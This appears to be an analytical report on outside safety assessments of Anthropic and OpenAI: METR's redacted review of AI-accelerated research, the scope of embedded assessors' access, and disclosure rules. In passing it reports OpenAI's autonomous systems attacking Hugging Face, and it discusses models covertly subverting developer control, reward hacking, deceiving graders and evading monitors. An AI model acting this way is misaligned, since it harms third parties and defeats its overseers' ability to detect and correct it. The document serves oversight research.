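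People leave out much of this uncertainty when they repeat the result. The news agency AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. That is a fair description of the central estimate, but readers would not guess from it that 1.3 was also a plausible answer.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the rate by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), rather than doubling it.

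Interviews gave mixed support for the 80% figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Setting up an experiment in an hour doesn't help much if it then waits a week for computing power, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

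METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table in this section pairs the withheld subjects listed in Bot Mutiny with related findings that METR could publish.

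| Question | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI estimates and their ranges | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing the acceleration? | Training compute ruled out, a rough share for AI, and some staff opinions | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Will it continue? | No obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

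Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that produce more capable models with the same computing power. The lack of estimates of this progress is a serious loss for readers, who can't see how quickly the methods improved. If faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, better methods presumably explain much of it.

Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment, but outsiders have very little information to check it against because details about bottlenecks are missing.

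METR could not always explain what was missing, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It said that its table or notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

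Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models safely, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had already written that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic said its research was not yet moving twice as fast.

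Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

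The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that the estimate was 1.97, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. Anthropic could have included that doubt in the public report without revealing how it trains models, and concerns about misuse or competition don't explain why it left the doubt out.

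METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger becomes serious, so a company that describes a borderline result as a clear negative may have less time to act. The public did not learn how close the result was until METR published its review on 5 November, about twelve weeks after press coverage of the August report.

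Outsiders could already make rough estimates from public information. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). The estimate assumed that a line of code was as useful as before. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase amounts to only a fourfold one. Other METR staff disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

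Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's public statement measured different things, although they seemed to conflict. A researcher can produce twice as much while the company's models improve only slightly faster, because the extra work may be less important or may wait for computing power. With inside access, METR could measure the models' progress more directly, include models the public had never seen and rule out one major explanation for the change. It could also compare Anthropic's private doubts with its public confidence.

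Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report and letting it publish the comparison, although Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

### Can trusted outsiders replace public evidence?

Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can examine secrets the public should not see, then report what those secrets imply. Cotra wants the public to have to take less on trust. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders still have to trust them not to lie, but don't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

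Very little is known about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, so Cotra thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of verifying what companies already say. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an evaluator to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

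Investors accept a financial auditor's opinion of accounts they can't inspect, but auditors follow detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and two competent auditors should reach similar answers. METR had no such rules for measuring the acceleration of AI research. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A trusted outsider can vouch that a document exists or a number is correct much more easily than they can vouch for a judgement on which well-informed people disagree, as METR's own team did.

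Cotra also argues that public evidence lets scientists outside the companies join the debate, which they can't do if they see only an evaluator's verdict. These scientists could suffer if humanity lost control of AI, but they would gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they might weigh speed against safety differently.

Anthropic has a better answer to Cotra's point that companies need to learn from one another. She wants them to publish enough detail for competitors to copy their methods of monitoring and alignment training, which would make other companies safer. But if Anthropic published what it had learned about training models more efficiently, competitors might just build powerful models sooner. Publishing such details would work against Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is therefore a safety argument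 as well as a commercial one.

The limit on what METR can publish also protects Anthropic's lead, so readers have good reason to ask how far it extends. Instructions for a better training method would clearly help a competitor. An estimate of how much methods have improved overall would help much less, although a competitor might learn from it that a line of research is worth funding. Anthropic could have let METR publish a broad range for such estimates, or agreed to release them after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors.

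METR's earlier reviews provide some support for Anthropic's approach. METR publicly called the company's argument inadequate in May and disagreed about the early-warning threshold in November, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have done. But the disagreements were useful to readers because METR explained them, so people could judge for themselves whether a small survey with a miscounted answer was a serious problem, or whether 1.97 should count as "not yet" 2.

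Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. She considers METR's report on an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face a good example of what evaluators can achieve under such limits. The report described its methods but left out the prompts and code. The November assessment fell much further short of her standard. Readers have the benchmark estimates but little basis for checking METR's views on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

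A second evaluator could reduce this problem without revealing any secrets. Anthropic could show the same private evidence to another qualified team and ask it to publish its own estimate before seeing METR's. If METR's estimate was 2, readers could be more confident that the evidence supported it if the other team's was 1.9, whereas with 1.2 they would see how much the estimate depended on who interpreted the evidence.

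Anthropic could also ask METR to state publicly whether Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November were justified, as it did in 2025 for the redactions to Anthropic's own report. METR could answer without disclosing the redacted material, and readers would learn whether someone who had seen it thought it needed to stay secret.

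## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its safety work from inside the company. Apollo and Transluce published many of their terms before they had any results, so readers could compare what OpenAI promised with what it delivered. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing in public about whether OpenAI had delivered what it promised.

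### From the pledge to the agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The promise also followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

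Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the attack showed why evaluators need to work inside companies. It said a test of the final snapshot could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two definitions the document depends on. A "safety claim" is a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test, and it should state its assumptions and limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training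 rewards deception. The principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz points out.

### What each assessor agreed to do

The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. "Not given" marks terms that these sources do not mention.

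| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
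| Systems and data | Selected public and unreleased models, training snapshots and data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
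| Duration | Four months, with six people | Not given | Not given | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | Not given | Not given | Not given | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Will publish findings as the work progresses; terms not given | Not given | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
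| May it disclose the effect of the limits? | Yes | Not given | Not given | Yes |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Within the selected run, METR can choose its own priorities and experiments. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

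The missing details about payment matter less because OpenAI has published a general policy. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on results. METR's reliance on donations is also public. But readers still need to know which of the other assessors accepted money.

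### What OpenAI can withhold

Under the terms Apollo and Transluce have described, both can publish a critical report. But OpenAI can keep some kinds of information out of it, which amounts to a veto over certain findings.

The terms improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work. One excerpt treated the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator might have needed permission even to describe the restrictions it worked under. Apollo and Transluce can now explain their restrictions publicly.

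OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from its report, a right about as broad as Anthropic's over METR's November report. Transluce's announcement does not include Apollo's explicit protection for unfavourable findings, but Transluce has editorial control and can say so if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

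Even Apollo's protection depends on what counts as confidential. In the 2025 excerpts, confidential information included the evaluator's own work. If the new agreements use the same definition, OpenAI could object to almost any finding as long as it gave a reason other than embarrassment.

Both assessors describe OpenAI's power as a right to *request* redactions, so it is unclear who decides if an assessor refuses. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also give the committee its unredacted findings, so people with authority over the company will see whatever the public does not, but they sit on the board of the company's own foundation.

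The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much stricter. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied to OpenAI's staff, it could tell the committee but not the public. The ban applies when outsiders know least about a model. It might end when OpenAI releases the model, because the 2025 contracts defined a "non-public" model by its status on the proposed publication date. Transluce has not said whether its agreement works the same way.

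The last restriction concerns what Apollo learns from employees. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to attest and Apollo can't find other proof, Apollo must leave the claim out, but may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

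Attestation has a legitimate purpose, because engineers can misremember facts and assessors can misunderstand them. But it works badly for facts that only a few people know and nobody wrote down. Readers should therefore look for how many attestations Apollo requested and how many OpenAI refused.

### Time to fix problems before publication

The principle that developers should have time to fix a problem before the public learns of it comes from software security. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainers privately, gives them time to repair it, and then publishes the details. If the finder published immediately, attackers could use the flaw before it was fixed.

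*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling software flaws that AI discovers. The plan draws on the case of the programming language PHP and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI is the finder under that plan, but in an embedded assessment the assessor is the finder and OpenAI is in the maintainer's position. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a part on "responsible disclosure periods". Transluce has agreed to give OpenAI its report in advance, but Transluce's announcement does not specify how many days.

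Delaying publication protects the public when publishing would help someone cause harm and the developer is working on a fix. The jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5 is a clear example. A weakness in the monitoring of internal agents may be another, because people who want to misuse the agents could exploit it.

Many findings from these assessments will be of little use to attackers but immediately useful to customers, regulators and other developers. For example, Apollo might conclude that a training method rewarded models for deceiving their graders, or Transluce might conclude that OpenAI's tests rarely catch manipulation. If OpenAI delayed publication of such findings until after a product launch or a vote on AI legislation, the delay would mainly protect OpenAI.

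Even a justified delay can be too long. If an assessor reported a serious problem on 1 December 2026 and the developer had 30 business days, the EU code's usual limit for tests after release, the public would learn of it on 12 January 2027, ignoring public holidays. If the developer launched the model on 15 December, people would use it for four weeks without knowing about the problem. The developer could either fix the problem before launch or let the assessor publish a short notice on launch day. The assessor would state only that it had reported a serious problem and whether the developer had fixed it, so an attacker would learn little.

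Fixes to AI models are also harder to verify than fixes to ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code and then check that the original attack fails. But a model trained to pass the test that exposed its deception may still deceive people in other situations. Assessors therefore need to run new tests on the retrained model before they report that the problem is gone. Transluce has access for only six weeks, so it may not be able to run these tests for a problem it finds near the end.

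### Three researchers lose their jobs

Six weeks before the agreements, a public dispute arose over OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

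OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety evaluator without following established procedures, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026).

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had previously been integral to the job. They addressed the letter to several safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed "a significant breach of trust". CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety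 warnings* (2026) reports that the company denied dismissing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. That depends on what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and what their managers had previously accepted. A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away its secrets, even if the recipient means well. But if staff had routinely talked to evaluators in the same way, the dismissals punished conduct that OpenAI had tolerated.

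Either way, the dispute shows why assessors can't rely on informal conversations. An employee who wants to help may not know what context they can share without revealing confidential information, and they could be fired for a mistake. The assessor can't tell readers how much it learned this way without exposing its sources.

The November agreements removed some of this uncertainty by formally permitting certain conversations. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

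Approved employees can now speak to assessors with less fear of breaking a rule. But the arrangement does not help employees who want to report a problem without management finding out, and who may have the most important information. OpenAI could let staff discuss safety concerns with assessors confidentially, while still requiring attestation before anything they say appears in a report. The company would still control whether its secrets were published, but would not know who had raised the concern.

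### Does the access match the promise?

Transluce says its own access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots". An assessor that has to request each document by name can't ask for one it has never heard of, but it might learn of that document by talking to an employee.

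In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks.

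The published plan helps in judging this dispute. Apollo was to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Data on one part of one model's training could support part of the first claim for that model. It would provide almost no evidence about the third claim, because assessing that claim requires records of how OpenAI's staff use models. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

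OpenAI had planned the work in two stages, so Chen's word "initial" could mean that the rest would come later. But OpenAI had said the first stage would include several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Meinke's account implies that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced, while Chen's implies that Apollo objected before the two sides had settled the scope.

Apollo could at least raise the problem in public because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without those rights, readers might have learned of the dispute only from a footnote in the final report, if at all. Chen's response suggests that using them can strain the relationship an assessor relies on for access.

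There is still a good case for a limited first phase. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An outsider who can read source code, training data and staff messages could do serious damage by accident, and OpenAI believed it had just found a leak to an evaluator. A small pilot lets OpenAI test its security rules before it gives anyone broader access. It also lets assessors find out which records are useful before they negotiate a longer project. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

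This argument supports starting small, but not describing a small start as employee-like access or citing it as evidence about models and systems the assessors never saw. It also weakens if the next phase never comes. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing a date for that phase and the additional access assessors will receive if the first one goes well. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then use that list to judge whether the limits were sensible precautions or kept Transluce from the important evidence.

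### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire is a useful case for deciding what an independence disclosure should cover. Goodfire's researchers study models' internal computations, so they may learn technical details about OpenAI's training that a rival such as Anthropic would value.

Stating only that "Anthropic is an investor" in Goodfire would be accurate but not very useful, because readers also need to know roughly what share Anthropic owns, whether it has a board seat or rights to information, and whether it buys Goodfire's services. A small holding with no special rights creates little danger, but a board seat would be much more serious, even with a small holding, because a director might learn about Goodfire's work for OpenAI.

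The investment could bias Goodfire's findings in either direction. Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, but as a Goodfire shareholder it also benefits if OpenAI is a satisfied customer and Goodfire grows. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At that price, a hypothetical 1% stake would have brought Anthropic more than $50 million.

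OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire may be a bigger conflict than Anthropic's investment. An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it is assessing has much the same problem as an evaluator discussing a job there. Goodfire's refusal makes this less worrying, but OpenAI could make another offer. AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts should cover both ties, but its checklist question about current employment would not reveal either. The part of OpenAI's protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" could cover acquisition talks as well as individuals' jobs.

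How much these ties matter depends on how OpenAI uses Goodfire's work. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A contractor with funding from a rival can still find real faults in a training run, and OpenAI can check them. But OpenAI introduced Goodfire, like the other three, as an independent assessor. If OpenAI later cites Goodfire's findings to reassure the public, it should publish both ties next to them.

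### Why access alone is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters because most of the argument about OpenAI's programme concerns what assessors can see. An assessor could have a desk, a company laptop and every document it requested and still be unable to show that a safety claim is true.

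Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose OpenAI's staff had used its models in a million sessions, and Apollo read 2,000 of them and found no attempts. If Apollo had picked the sessions at random and could recognise every attempt, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.15%, which would still allow up to 1,500 attempts across the million sessions. If Apollo could recognise only half of all attempts, that limit would rise to about 3,000. And if OpenAI had chosen the 2,000 sessions, Apollo could infer very little about the rest.

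Access makes such a test possible, but the test's value depends on how the assessors choose the sample and how well they can spot the behaviour. They can measure how well they spot it by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many their reviewers find.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. According to the paper, this work may achieve little if assessors have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Developers can help by stating their claims precisely before the assessment starts, including what result would prove each one wrong. Otherwise they could narrow a claim afterwards to fit the findings.

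In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks for reports that specify the claim being tested. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists other details that assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. This list would help a reader judge a test of a single model, but for embedded assessments it also needs to include who selected the models, transcripts and records that the assessors examined.
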